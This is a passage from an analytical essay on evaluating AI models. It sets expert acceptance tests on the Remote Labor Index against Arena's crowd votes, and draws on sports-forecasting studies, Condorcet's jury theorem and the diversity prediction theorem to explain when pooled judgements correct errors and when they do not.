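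A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI agents' work, according to Jones (2025) in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had 2.5% of its projects accepted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported acceptance rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index has 240 projects, according to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, so the best result rose from 6 accepted projects to 99.

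Fable 5.2 therefore completed about twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. With 240 projects, each rate has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap. Text Arena, however, scored Opus 5.5 slightly higher, at 1507 ±6 against 1502 ±8 for Fable 5.2. This is probably because, as Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and its advantage lies in difficult, complex or long tasks. If so, even expert voters would have trouble telling the two apart on everyday chat requests, and part of the case for expert review is a case for testing models on harder tasks.

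The index also has weaknesses as a test for hidden errors. Its judges assess work as a client would, and a client can miss errors. For example, a floor plan might look finished but break the fire code. HRD America's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that polished visual work can sway human judges, so presentation may affect these results as well as leaderboard votes. Early failures were also often obvious. According to the same reader's comment, 35.7% of them were due to incomplete or malformed work.

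The projects are also tidier than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index alongside two similar tests, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An agent could score 100% without being able to do everything else a freelancer has to do, such as finding clients, working out what they want and dealing with their changes of mind.

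### Being preferred and being acceptable

A simple calculation shows what a preference ranking leaves out. Suppose model A produces acceptable work in a share a of projects, and model B in a share b. A judge who sees both attempts picks the acceptable one if there is only one, and otherwise tosses a coin. Then

P(judge picks A) = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

How often the judge prefers one system depends only on the difference between the two acceptance rates. With Manus at 2.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.8%, the judge would pick Manus 51% of the time. The result would be the same if the rates were 99.2% and 97.5%, even though a client would then have to redo almost nothing instead of nearly everything.

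The formula gives Fable 5.2 a win rate of about 60% against Opus 5.5, a lead of roughly 70 Elo points. Pairwise comparisons would therefore have revealed the difference between them, given the right tasks and judges who can recognise acceptable work. But they wouldn't have shown that Fable 5.2 falls short on more than half of the projects.

The Remote Labor Index reduces the risk that reviewers grow stricter over time, as Arena's voters did, because its judges compare each attempt with a fixed piece of professional work. The judgment is still comparative, but the standard is work that clients have paid for.

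An acceptance test can also hide progress. A model that improves from meeting half of a task's requirements to meeting 90% of them still fails, although its work may now take an hour to fix instead of a day. For someone who will revise the draft anyway, a comparison between two models can be more useful than learning that both would fail. Whether the answer is good enough matters more to someone like Anna, who would act on it as it stands.

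## What sports forecasting shows about markets, crowds and pundits

When Epoch's graders and Arena's voters disagree about two models, no later event shows who was right. Sports forecasts, however, can soon be checked against results that don't depend on anyone's taste. Bookmakers, newspaper columnists, amateurs and computer models all forecast the same matches, and a single league season provides hundreds of matches on which to compare them.

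Researchers have used sports forecasts to compare markets with pundits (media experts and professional tipsters who publish forecasts), a crowd's average forecast with pundits, that average with the forecasts of the crowd's own members, and human judgement with statistical models. These four comparisons are easy to confuse, but a crowd can do well in one and badly in another. Its average may beat nearly all of its members and still lose to a professional.

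### Reading a forecast from a price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays €1 for a Bayern Munich win trades at 60 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of a win at about 60%.

Bookmakers' odds can also be converted into probabilities by removing the bookmaker's margin. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.80 on a home win, 3.75 on a draw and 4.50 on an away win. Odds of 1.80 mean that a winning €10 bet returns €18, including the stake. Dividing 1 by each number gives 55.6%, 26.7% and 22.2%, which add up to 104.4% because they include a margin of 4.4 points. Scaling the three percentages down to total 100% gives about 53%, 26% and 21%.

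The simplest way to score such forecasts is the hit rate, the share of matches in which the result forecast as most likely happened. Even a perfect forecaster would get 47% of matches like this one wrong, so a hit rate a little over half is respectable in football. A stricter test is calibration, which measures whether teams given a 30% chance win 30% of the time.

Betting odds combine expert judgement with the opinion of a crowd. A bookmaker's staff set the first price, and many bookmakers then adjust it as bets come in. *Issues in Sports Forecasting* (Stekler, Sendor and Verlander, 2009) reviews research on professional basketball in which closing prices were closer to the results than opening prices. The bettors had improved on the bookmakers' prices, but by too little to matter economically.

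### Markets against pundits

Spann and Skiera's *Sports forecasting* (2009) makes the most direct comparison between a prediction market, a bookmaker's odds and published tips, using three seasons of Germany's top football league. The bookmaker was state-owned. Market prices and odds were available for 837 games, 678 of which also had tips. The table gives the results for those 678 games, taken from a summary by Kendall, with the numbers of games calculated from the percentages.

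| Forecast | Correct | Games | Return on bets if there were no fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 54.28% | 368 | 16.20% |
| Betting odds | 53.69% | 364 | 13.49% |
| Home win every time | 50.88% | 345 | 12.44% |
| Pundits | 42.63% | 289 | −0.19% |

The market and the odds were four games apart, a negligible difference over three seasons, and the odds were slightly ahead across all 837 games. The pundits got 79 fewer games right than the market. They beat random picks, which were right 38% of the time, but would have done better by picking the home team every week. Newspaper columnists may avoid doing that because predicting nine home wins a week would make a dull column.

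The returns are weaker evidence of skill than the hit rates. Someone who knew nothing about football could have made 12.44% before fees by backing every home team, so most of the market's 16.20% return can be explained without special insight. With the bookmaker's actual fee of 25%, Spann and Skiera found no forecast that made money systematically.

They also found that a weighted average of the sources was slightly more accurate than any one of them. A rule based on agreement did much better, but it worked by identifying the safer games and didn't improve the forecast for any of them. The market, the odds and the pundits all picked the same result in 380 games, and they were right in 57.11% of those. The totals in the table imply that in the other 298 games, the market was right 151 times (51%) and the pundits 72 times (24%). The pundits' record in those games is about what someone would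 get by choosing at random between the two results that the market rated less likely.

The German result shows that the published tips were poor, but it doesn't show that expertise was useless. Reade (2014), in *Information and predictability*, says that the tips came from a tipster at one sports paper, *Sport Bild*, so the comparison was between a single source of tips and a whole market. He also points out that the market's traders used virtual money. They still matched a professional bookmaker, whose odds were themselves an expert forecast.

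Later work compared bookmakers with betting exchanges, which are prediction markets where customers bet against each other rather than against a firm. Franck and colleagues (2010) studied 5,478 football games and found that an exchange predicted results more accurately than the bookmakers. Reade interprets this line of research more cautiously, as showing that exchanges offered customers better odds but not necessarily more accurate forecasts. Any advantage exchanges have in accuracy is probably small.

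Pundits in other sports have done better than the German ones but have not beaten the market. Stekler and colleagues report that in horse racing, professional handicappers picked the winner 28.7% of the time, while the bettors' favourite won 29.4% of the time. Racing bettors in many countries stake too much on outsiders and too little on favourites, but studies found that official handicappers and newspaper forecasters showed this bias even more strongly.

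Markets can also forecast poorly. *On the Forecast Accuracy of Sports Prediction Markets* describes one for the 2002 football World Cup that did hardly better than chance, although an earlier market of the same kind had clearly beaten random picks. The researchers found no single factor that explained when their market was accurate. Stekler and colleagues mention another study of that tournament, in which people who knew football well also did no better than chance. Perhaps the 2002 World Cup was hard to predict, and with only a few dozen matches, a handful of upsets can make any forecaster's record look poor.

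### Amateur tipsters on Oddsportal

A market weights opinions by the money staked on them, so a confident trader can count for more. An Arena vote is more like an amateur's tip, which counts the same whoever gives it. Oddsportal, a website that compares bookmakers' odds, lets any registered user post tips and ranks users by the return their tips would have earned, but it offers no prizes.

Reade took matches from the top five English football leagues between 2011 and 2014 and treated the result most tipsters chose as the crowd's forecast. As a plain forecast, it was less accurate than both the bookmakers and the prediction markets.

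But a weaker forecast can still contain information that the odds have missed. Brown and Reade (2018), in *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds*, tested this using every tip that 4,995 randomly chosen Oddsportal users posted from January 2012 to January 2017. The tips covered 231,842 sporting events. When most tipsters had backed a team, it won 1.6 percentage points more often than its odds implied.

That is enough to turn a loss into a small profit. Betting on everything in their data would have lost 2.278% of the money staked. Betting only when a majority backed the outcome, in events with at least two tips, would have earned 1.317% over 68,339 bets. If the bets are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the true return was probably between 0.6% and 2.1%. Brown and Reade used the average odds across bookmakers, so a bettor who chose the bookmaker with the best odds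 each time could have done better.

The tips added a little information to the odds. Brown and Reade fitted their models to the first half of the data and tested them on the second, and including the tips alongside the odds cut the squared forecasting error by only about 0.03%. Oddsportal's ranking system may help to explain why the tips added anything. A tipster gains nothing by repeating that a strong favourite will win, and climbs the table by finding teams whose odds are too generous. A crowd that looks for errors in the odds can be useful alongside them but a poor substitute for them.

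Brown and Reade also compared all tipsters with two smaller groups: those who had posted more tips than the median tipster on the same event, and those who had earned a better return than the median.

| Whose majority to follow | Bets | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All tipsters | 68,339 | 1.317% |
| More experienced tipsters | 74,013 | 0.824% |
| Tipsters with better past returns | 74,028 | 1.117% |

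The whole crowd performed best, though not by a significant margin. Brown and Reade conclude that the accuracy came from the whole crowd rather than a skilled few, and that diversity of opinion may matter as much as a good track record.

This was a weak test of selection, though. The average event had 3.18 tips and more than half had just one, so keeping the better half of the tipsters often meant relying on one or two people. Having fewer tips could have cancelled out any gain from the remaining tipsters' skill. Past returns are also a noisy guide to ability, because a few lucky wins at long odds can lift a mediocre tipster above a good one. The experiment shows that discarding half of a very small group doesn't help, but a large crowd might still contain better forecasters worth finding. Brown and Reade cite two studies from other settings in which selection by past accuracy did improve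 forecasts.

The tips also weren't independent, because users could see earlier tips before posting their own, and some may have copied them. Brown and Reade suspect that the crowd would have been more accurate if tipping had been blind. Votes in Arena's battles are more independent, since voters don't see how others judged the same answers.

### Former players against the public

Newspaper tipsters may be a poor sample of experts. Former professional footballers who work as pundits have a stronger claim to expertise, and *Expert performance and crowd wisdom* (Butler, Butler and Eakins, 2020) compared their forecasts of English Premier League scores with those of laypeople over three seasons.

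The former players were better forecasters than individual laypeople. They would also have made money betting on their forecasts, while the laypeople and the crowd would have lost money. However, the results partly supported the view that the crowd's combined forecast was the most accurate.

Individual pundits forecast better than individual members of the public, but the public's pooled forecasts arguably beat the pundits'. Forecasters can rank differently on profit than on precision. A forecast of 2–1 is nearly right if the match ends 1–1, but a bet on that exact score loses the whole stake. Bets on exact scores also pay long odds, so a few correct calls can decide who ends the season in profit. Both groups also had biases, such as favouring particular scores.

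Other comparisons of experts and laypeople are just as divided. Brown and Reade cite one study in which experts did better, partly because the laypeople tended to pick teams they had heard of. They also cite a study of the 2014 World Cup in which a crowd of laypeople beat a group of five experts. Name recognition predicts results surprisingly well in sport because famous teams tend to be good, but bookmakers also know which teams are famous, and a third study found that lay predictions added nothing to the betting odds.

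### A whole league table

Predicting the final order of all 20 Premier League clubs looks more like ranking AI models than picking the winner of a match does. Allen and Webber (2025) studied this task in *Consensus, Diversity and the Wisdom of the Crowd*. Customers of two Bristol pubs made predictions for the 2018/19 and 2019/20 seasons, 33 of them in the first and 39 in the second. For the pundits' forecasts, Allen and Webber collected 12 published predictions for the first season and 9 for the second. For the bookmakers' forecast, they averaged each club's odds of winning the league across more than 20 bookmakers each season, then ranked the clubs by the result.

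An entry's score is the sum of the squared gaps between the 20 clubs' predicted and actual places, so a perfect entry scores zero. The table gives two scores for each group. "Typical member" is the average of the members' individual scores, and "group average" is the score of a single entry made by averaging the members' predicted places for each club.

| Group | 2018/19: typical member | 2018/19: group average | 2019/20: typical member | 2019/20: group average |
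|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pub A | 257.9 | 114.2 | 416.3 | 326.9 |
| Pub B | 269.2 | 171.1 | 402.4 | 322.4 |
| Pundits | 229.5 | 133.8 | 369.6 | 319.1 |
| Bookmakers | – | 96 | – | 340 |

Allen and Webber compare the bookmakers with the typical pundit and the typical pub customer. In both seasons, the bookmakers came first, the pundit second and the pub customer last. The pub customers trailed even though they submitted their entries in September, after four or five rounds of matches, while the pundits published theirs before the season began.

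The bookmakers' score, however, is for a single ranking that already combines many firms' odds, so it is fairer to compare it with the other groups' averages. On that comparison, the bookmakers' lead in the first season is much smaller, and in the second season all three group averages beat them.

That comparison is uneven, because a pub's average predictions don't have to form a league table, while a bookmaker's ranking has to give every club a whole-number place. If half of a pub expects a club to finish 8th and half expects 16th, the average of 12th can't be very wrong. When Allen and Webber turned pub B's averages for 2019/20 back into a league table, its error rose from 322 to 394, well above the bookmakers' 340. Doing the same for pub A, from its published placings, gives 378. On equal terms, the bookmakers beat both pubs, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

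The pub crowd did well against its own members. Pub B's average prediction for 2019/20 beat those of 13 of its 15 members. When the average was converted to a whole-number table, it beat 9 of them. Arithmetic guarantees the average some advantage over the typical member, but doesn't determine how large that advantage is.

In most of Allen and Webber's groups, at least one person beat the average, and the best pub entry each year beat every pundit. They take this as evidence against the wisdom of crowds, but that is too strict a test. Somebody in a group of 15 or 24 will usually have a good year, and nobody could have named that person in September, whereas the average is available before the season starts.

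Their stronger evidence concerns surprises such as Sheffield United, which had just been promoted to the league in 2019. Promoted clubs often struggle, and eight of pub B's 15 customers and six of the nine pundits predicted that the club would finish last. The bookmakers predicted 19th. It finished ninth, and that one miss accounts for 100 of the bookmakers' 340 points.

Adding more people didn't reduce the error. The nine pundits' average had an error of 319.1 that season. When Allen and Webber pooled the pundits with both pubs, 48 forecasters in all, the error was 321.1. Almost everyone had made the same mistake about Sheffield United, so the extra opinions couldn't cancel it out. The miss shows that a near-unanimous crowd can be badly wrong, though it doesn't prove that the forecasts were unreasonable, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

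In the previous season, Wolverhampton Wanderers, also newly promoted, finished a surprising seventh. The bookmakers had predicted seventh and the pundits 10th, while customers at the two pubs had predicted 14th and 17th. In this case the professionals read the evidence better than the public did, and averaging the predictions within a pub couldn't make up for evidence its customers had overlooked.

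### Judgement against statistical models

Some of Allen and Webber's "pundits" were computer models, including one from the statistics site FiveThirtyEight and a "supercomputer" run by the broadcaster Sky. Other studies compare models with human judgement directly, and the largest is about American football.

Song and colleagues (2007) gathered about 31,000 forecasts of National Football League games from the 2000 and 2001 seasons. Nearly 18,000 came from 70 experts, mostly sports commentators, and the rest came from statistical systems. A typical system gives each team a rating based on how often it has won, by how much and against whom, and then picks the team with the higher rating. Stekler, who also worked on that study, reports with other colleagues that experts and systems each picked the winner about 62% of the time, compared with 66% for the betting market.

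This surprised forecasting researchers, who generally expect statistical methods to beat expert judgement. The systems did have the advantage of more consistent accuracy. Someone who follows a single commentator might pick a poor one, while reasonable models perform similarly.

Neither group was especially accurate. Stekler and colleagues also describe a rating system published by the *New York Times* that was right in 61% of games over a longer period, about the same as always picking the home team. The newspaper's sports editor was right in 60%. When the commentators and systems in the large study forecast whether a team would do better than the betting market's forecast, both were right about half the time, no better than chance.

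In soccer, where bookmakers rather than journalists supply the human judgement, people and models have also been about equally accurate. Stekler and colleagues cite research that found virtually no difference in accuracy between English bookmakers' odds and a complex statistical model.

Models can now use better data, such as expected goals, which measure how many goals a team's chances would normally produce. *Can simple models predict football — and beat the odds?* (2026) tests a model based on expected goals over eleven German seasons up to 2024/25. The bookmakers' odds tended to be better calibrated than the model, but the model captured some information missing from the odds, and simulated bets based on it returned about 10% at average prices. The profit came mainly from bets on home wins, while bets on away teams consistently lost money. Returns also varied a lot between seasons, so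 the model would need to be tested on future matches before a bettor could rely on the 10% figure.

### What the results support together

The betting market has the best forecasting record in these studies. Stekler and colleagues found no expert or statistical system that consistently beat it across sports, though they found exceptions in American college basketball, where a rating system predicted a tournament better than the market did.

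Some experts forecast well in these studies, so the results don't show that amateurs beat experts in general. The German bookmaker did as well as the traders, and the bookmakers who placed Wolves seventh knew something that the fans in two pubs did not. The *Sport Bild* tips also came from an expert, but they were poor. One difference is that bookmakers lose money on bad prices, while a columnist can keep a column despite poor tips. Stekler and colleagues suggest that experts with a financial stake are likely to know more. Money can't be the whole explanation, since the German market used virtual currency and Oddsportal's tipsters compete only for a place in a table. The bookmakers, traders and tipsters all had their results tracked, but none of the studies tested whether this made them more accurate.

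Pooling forecasts has a more modest record than the market. A crowd's average forecast was a safer choice than a randomly chosen member's, and it sometimes beat individual pundits. It didn't reliably beat good professionals, and it failed when everyone had missed the same thing. Adding another kind of forecast to the odds helped in some cases, such as the Oddsportal tips and the expected-goals model, but the gains in accuracy were usually small. In horse racing, adding the handicappers' picks to the odds did not significantly improve accuracy.

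The sports evidence is a reason to trust many votes over one on AI leaderboards, but not to expect Arena's ranking to be as accurate as a betting market, especially since Arena's voters, unlike bettors, may never find out that they were wrong.

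## When pooling judgements removes error and when it does not

Adding fans' forecasts from two pubs to the pundits' forecasts did not correct the prediction for Sheffield United, because almost everyone had made the same mistake. Two mathematical results, one about votes and one about numerical estimates, explain when extra judges help.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published a result about majority votes in 1785. Suppose a jury must choose between two verdicts, one of which is correct. Each juror has the same probability of being right, which is more than one half, and their errors are independent, so one juror being wrong does not make the others more or less likely to be wrong. As the jury grows, its majority becomes more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty.

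With three jurors, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each juror is right 55% of the time, this gives 57%. The same reasoning, applied to larger juries, gives the figures below.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
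| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The last column is the theorem in reverse. When voters are slightly worse than a coin toss, a large majority is almost always wrong.

The assumption of independence can fail even when a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that their votes can still be correlated, because the same evidence, habits of thought or even hot room may affect them all. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this happens in perhaps every courtroom and in many expert panels. If a witness lies convincingly to twelve jurors, adding a hundred more who hear the same testimony won't help much.

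Suppose 80% of questions are straightforward, and each voter gets them right 70% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and each voter gets those right only 30% of the time. Overall, a voter is right 62% of the time. A majority of 101 such voters will get nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, for a total of about 80%. Adding more voters would not improve this. If errors were independent, the same majority would be right 99% of the time. The majority is still more accurate than a single voter overall, but it is much less accurate on the misleading questions.

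*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version. As a crowd grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated crowd is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies. For n voters whose errors have an average correlation of γ,

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

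If the correlation between voters' errors is 0.1, pooling a thousand voters gives about the same precision as pooling ten independent voters. In the example above, the correlation is about 0.11, so a crowd of any size would be no more precise than about nine independent voters.

Voters' errors are correlated if voters tend to go wrong on the same questions. Voters have a shared bias if most of them err in the same direction, for example by overrating confident answers. Both limit how much error pooling can remove, but a shared bias can also put the wrong model at the top of the leaderboard.

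Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of correlation in a panel of nine AI models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. By the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be cases where the people were wrong.

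Correlation also makes unanimous agreement less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels whose members are each right 70% of the time. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong on about one in twenty million questions. If the underlying correlation between advisers is 0.2, that rises to about one in 2,000, and at 0.5 it rises to one in 66.

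The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that large groups are plausibly more reliable than small ones, but that even huge groups can be wrong. That seems true of votes on AI quality too, provided voters are right more often than wrong about what the ranking is supposed to measure.

### The diversity prediction theorem

The second result, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised in 2007, concerns estimates. Write t for the true value, x for one person's estimate and m for the crowd's average estimate. A person's error, x − t, is the sum of x − m and m − t. Squaring this and averaging over the crowd gives

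average of (x − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (x − m)²

The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranged, the equation is Page's theorem:

crowd error = average error − diversity

Diversity here means how widely the estimates are spread, not how different the people are. Allen and Webber illustrate the theorem with seven players who predict the final places in an imaginary football league. The results for two of the clubs are very different.

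| Club | Actual place | Predicted places | Average prediction | Average error | Diversity | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 1 | 5, 5, 2, 6, 4, 5, 6 | 4.71 | 15.43 | 1.63 | 13.80 |
| Manchester United | 4 | 6, 1, 1, 1, 6, 3, 5 | 3.29 | 5.29 | 4.78 | 0.51 |

Some players placed Manchester United too high and others too low, so their errors nearly cancelled when averaged. Everyone placed Liverpool too low, so averaging removed only about a tenth of the error.

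Adding diversity can make a crowd's prediction worse. If an eighth player put Liverpool 12th, diversity would rise from 1.63 to 7.23, but the crowd error would also rise, from 13.80 to 21.39. A new opinion helps if it offsets the others' mistakes, but the theorem can't be used to predict whether it will. Seven players who all predicted the right place would have no error and no diversity, so Allen and Webber are wrong to infer from the theorem that a small crowd error requires a large average error and a lot of diversity.

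The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more basic objection in *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* (2007). The theorem is an identity, true of any set of numbers. It would hold even if a group of experts' weights in pounds were used as forecasts of the oil price, so it can't be evidence that crowds are wise.

Yudkowsky adds that the advantage of averaging depends on squaring the errors. Suppose two students overestimate an answer by 1 and by 9, and a teacher deducts the square root of each error from their marks. They lose 1 and 3 marks, an average of 2. If both hand in their average estimate, which is off by 5, they each lose 2.24. So when everyone errs in the same direction, averaging can increase the average penalty under a different scoring rule. The theorem is still useful because it separates the errors that cancel from those that remain after averaging.

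That calculation, however, requires knowing the true value. Allen and Webber could wait for the season to end to learn it. On Arena, we can measure how much voters disagree, but not how far their average is from the true value.

### Football fans who kept backing the favourite

In one sports experiment on shared bias, fans had money at stake and saw results every week, but they still erred in the same direction. The experiment used point spreads, which bookmakers set to make uneven games harder to predict. If a basketball team is the favourite by 10 points, a bet on it wins only if the team wins by more than 10. A bet on the underdog wins if the underdog wins the game or loses by less than 10. A well-set spread gives each bet about an even chance of winning.

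Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, followed enthusiastic American football fans who wagered over $20,000 on their predictions across a season. The researchers had raised the spreads so that bets on favourites were more likely to lose, so a wise crowd would have mostly picked underdogs. According to a press release on the study, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), the crowd picked favourites 89% of the time. Bettors who were warned that the spreads had been raised still picked favourites 83% of the time.

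The fans didn't learn from their losses either, and their bias grew as the season went on. Simmons and colleagues think this fits how people explain their own results. A fan may credit good instincts when the favourite covers the spread, and blame a lost bet on a dropped pass.

In Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, Simmons explains the underlying mistake. People first ask which team will win, an easier question whose answer is usually the favourite. They then rarely abandon that first impression when they consider the spread. Education didn't seem to help. In a contest at the Wharton business school with 239 predictions, all of Simmons's colleagues picked significantly more favourites than underdogs. Simmons won by following a statistical model.

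When fans estimated the difference in points instead of choosing a side, their predictions were unbiased and more accurate. Suppose a team is about 7 points better than its opponent, and the researchers set the spread at 10. Most fans who are asked to choose a side think of the better team and pick it. If they are asked for a margin instead, some say 4 and others say 10, and their average of 7 is below the spread, so it favours the underdog. The fans already had the knowledge they needed, but they didn't use it when choosing a side.

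Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, found a milder version of the bias among 248 people who predicted basketball games without betting on them. People picked the favourite in 64.4% of individual predictions, but the majority picked it in 34 of the 44 games (77%), so majority voting strengthened the lean towards favourites. Favourites happened to beat the spread in 26 of those games, so the bias did less harm than it might have. But how strongly people backed a favourite was not significantly related to whether it beat the spread.

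In the study, the faster people named the likely winner of a game, the more confident they tended to be and the more often they backed the favourite against the spread. Speed and confidence were therefore poor signs of sound judgement, which makes the study relevant to quick votes as well.

Another way to change the question is to ask people for their own answer and their prediction of what others will say, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. This can select a correct minority answer if the people who hold it know that most others disagree. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* reports that the method beat majority voting, media experts and an Elo rating. The researchers call their results exploratory, and the participants came from a pool of only 100 people.

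### Tennis betting when the football is on

A larger crowd can also help in ways that neither theorem describes. In a betting market, more participants mean more money to be made from good information, which gives people a reason to look for it.

*The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* (Brown and Yang, 2018) tests whether crowd size matters, using betting on the Queen's Club tennis tournament, held in London every June. In even years the tournament coincides with the football World Cup or European Championship, or with the build-up, which draws bettors away. Brown and Yang compared even and odd years from 2008 to 2013, using more than 13 million second-by-second prices from 271 matches on the betting exchange Betfair.

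In the football years, people bet 18% less often before matches and 15% less often during them, but the average bet was about the same size. This suggests that fewer people were betting, rather than the same people betting less. The forecasts were also worse. The average gap between a player's implied chance of winning and the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, was 13% larger before matches and 16% larger during them.

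Brown and Yang also measured how often a simple statistical model based on the prices gave a randomly chosen winner a better chance than a randomly chosen loser. Before matches, it did so 89% of the time in years without football and 80% of the time in years with it.

However, the smaller crowd's prices were better calibrated by one of the study's measures. According to a line fitted to the pre-match prices, players the market gave an 80% chance won about 83% of the time in the football years, when the crowd was smaller, and about 91% in the others. Favourites won more often in the years without football, even more often than the larger crowd expected, and that alone would make forecasts look sharper. The players' rankings didn't differ significantly between the two sets of years, but with only three tournaments of each kind, luck could still have had a large effect. The study is smaller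 than its 13 million prices make it look, because they all come from those six tournaments.

The study is still decent evidence that a market forecasts better with more participants. It is more convincing than a comparison of popular and obscure events, which may differ in how hard they are to predict. Brown and Yang can't say why the extra bettors helped. They may have brought new knowledge, or their money may have made it worthwhile for specialists to study the players, build models, or buy a courtside seat and bet before the television audience saw the point.

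### How AI votes differ from sports forecasts

The table compares the conditions under which people make sports forecasts and cast votes on Arena.

| | Sports forecasts | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Does a later event settle who was right? | Yes, within hours or months | Usually not, and the ranking doesn't use it if one does |
| Does a mistake cost anything? | Bettors lose money; tipsters may lose standing | Nothing, unless the voter acts on the answer |
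| Do judges get feedback? | Yes, from the result | They learn the models' names |
| Can they abstain? | Bettors can skip a game; entrants in the pub competition had to place every club | Yes, by leaving, or by voting for a tie or "both are bad" |
| Are their errors independent? | Partly; forecasters share news and may see the odds | Partly; votes are blind, but voters may share tastes and gaps in knowledge |

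The most important difference is that chess and football ratings start from match results, while Arena's start from voters' opinions, even though both can use much the same formulas. A checkmate counts even if every spectator preferred the loser's play. If chess ratings came from spectators' votes on who had played better, the formula would work just as well and the scores would predict future votes, but players could raise their ratings with dramatic sacrifices that lose games.

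Condorcet's theorem also requires that one option be correct, which is true for a question about a notice period but perhaps not for a request for a wedding toast. The theorem therefore applies only when people use the ranking as a guide to accuracy rather than preference, and then it matters whether voters pick the more accurate answer more than half the time. They probably do when one model is much better, but they may not when both answers look fine and only one has a hidden error.

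It is less clear how much the lack of stakes matters. The fans in Simmons's study bet money and remained biased, while traders in the German football market used virtual currency and predicted results as accurately as a bookmaker. Money also gives confident traders more influence, whereas Arena counts all votes equally.

Feedback didn't correct the football fans' errors either, though they did receive some that was relevant. An Arena voter who picks a wrong answer about tax law learns which company made the model but may not learn that the answer was wrong.

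The option to abstain should count in Arena's favour. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that the classical theorem assumes everyone picks exactly one of two options. Letting people opt out can improve a vote. Suppose 200 voters know a subject and are right 90% of the time, while 800 others guess. If everyone votes, 58% of the votes are correct. If 600 of the guessers abstain, the figure rises to 70%. This works only if people know when they are guessing. The landlord who likes the friendly letter has no reason to abstain, and the basketball study suggests that a quick, confident impression can be biased.

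Blind voting helps make Arena's votes independent, as does usually having only one person judge each pair of answers. A misleading answer therefore usually misleads only one voter, whereas a lying witness can fool a whole jury. But a model that habitually sounds more certain than it should will mislead different voters in thousands of battles.

Even a small bias shared by voters can reverse the order of two closely matched models. Suppose model A gives the better answer in 52% of its battles with model B, but in 6 of every 100 battles a voter who should have picked A picks B for its confident tone. A then wins only 46% of the votes. On Arena's scale, a true lead of 14 points for A becomes a lead of 28 points for B. That 42-point swing is larger than the 26 points that separated the top ten in late November. With 10,000 votes, the 95% confidence interval for A's share runs from about 45% to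 47%, well below the true 52%, and more votes would only make the wrong order look more certain. If A gave the better answer in 76% of the battles, a lead of 200 points, the same bias would reduce its share to 70% and A would still rank above B.

### Which lessons carry over

Pooling votes on AI quality has the same benefit and the same failures as pooling other judgements. A crowd can be confident, experienced and nearly unanimous and still be wrong, and adding more people who overlook the same thing won't correct the error.

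The good record of betting markets doesn't apply to Arena, because its voters can't profit by correcting the ranking. For the same reason, the tennis study is a poor argument for collecting more votes. More bettors may have encouraged specialists to find new information, but another 100,000 Arena votes wouldn't give anyone a reason to check a model's facts. The extra votes would help mainly by narrowing the margins of error, or by including people who notice different things.

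The point-spread experiment suggests that Arena could try asking voters how many mistakes they found, or whether they would send the letter unchanged. "Which answer is better?" may be hard enough that voters instead answer "Which one looks better?", much as fans replaced a question about the spread with one about the winner. But football fans had a good idea of the margin once asked about it, whereas a voter who doesn't know the legal notice period can't supply it, however the question is worded.

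## Whether voters reward substance or presentation

Researchers can partly check whether Arena's voters pick the answer that merely looks better, because the vote records include the answers as well as the choices. They can count the words, headings and bold phrases in each answer, then test whether the longer or more heavily formatted one wins more often than expected from the models' strengths.

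If voters favor longer answers, they may still be choosing well, because a longer answer may also be a better one. Most of the disagreement about presentation is about whether the longer answers voters prefer are better.

### Style control as an equation

In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that model A beats model B are A's strength divided by B's. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

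ln(odds that A wins) = ln a − ln b

Style control adds a term for each measured difference in presentation:

ln(odds that A wins) = ln a − ln b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, such as length, in standard deviations (roughly, the typical size of such a difference). Each c is that feature's weight, which the computer estimates from the votes along with the strengths. A positive weight for length means that longer answers win more often than the strengths alone would predict.

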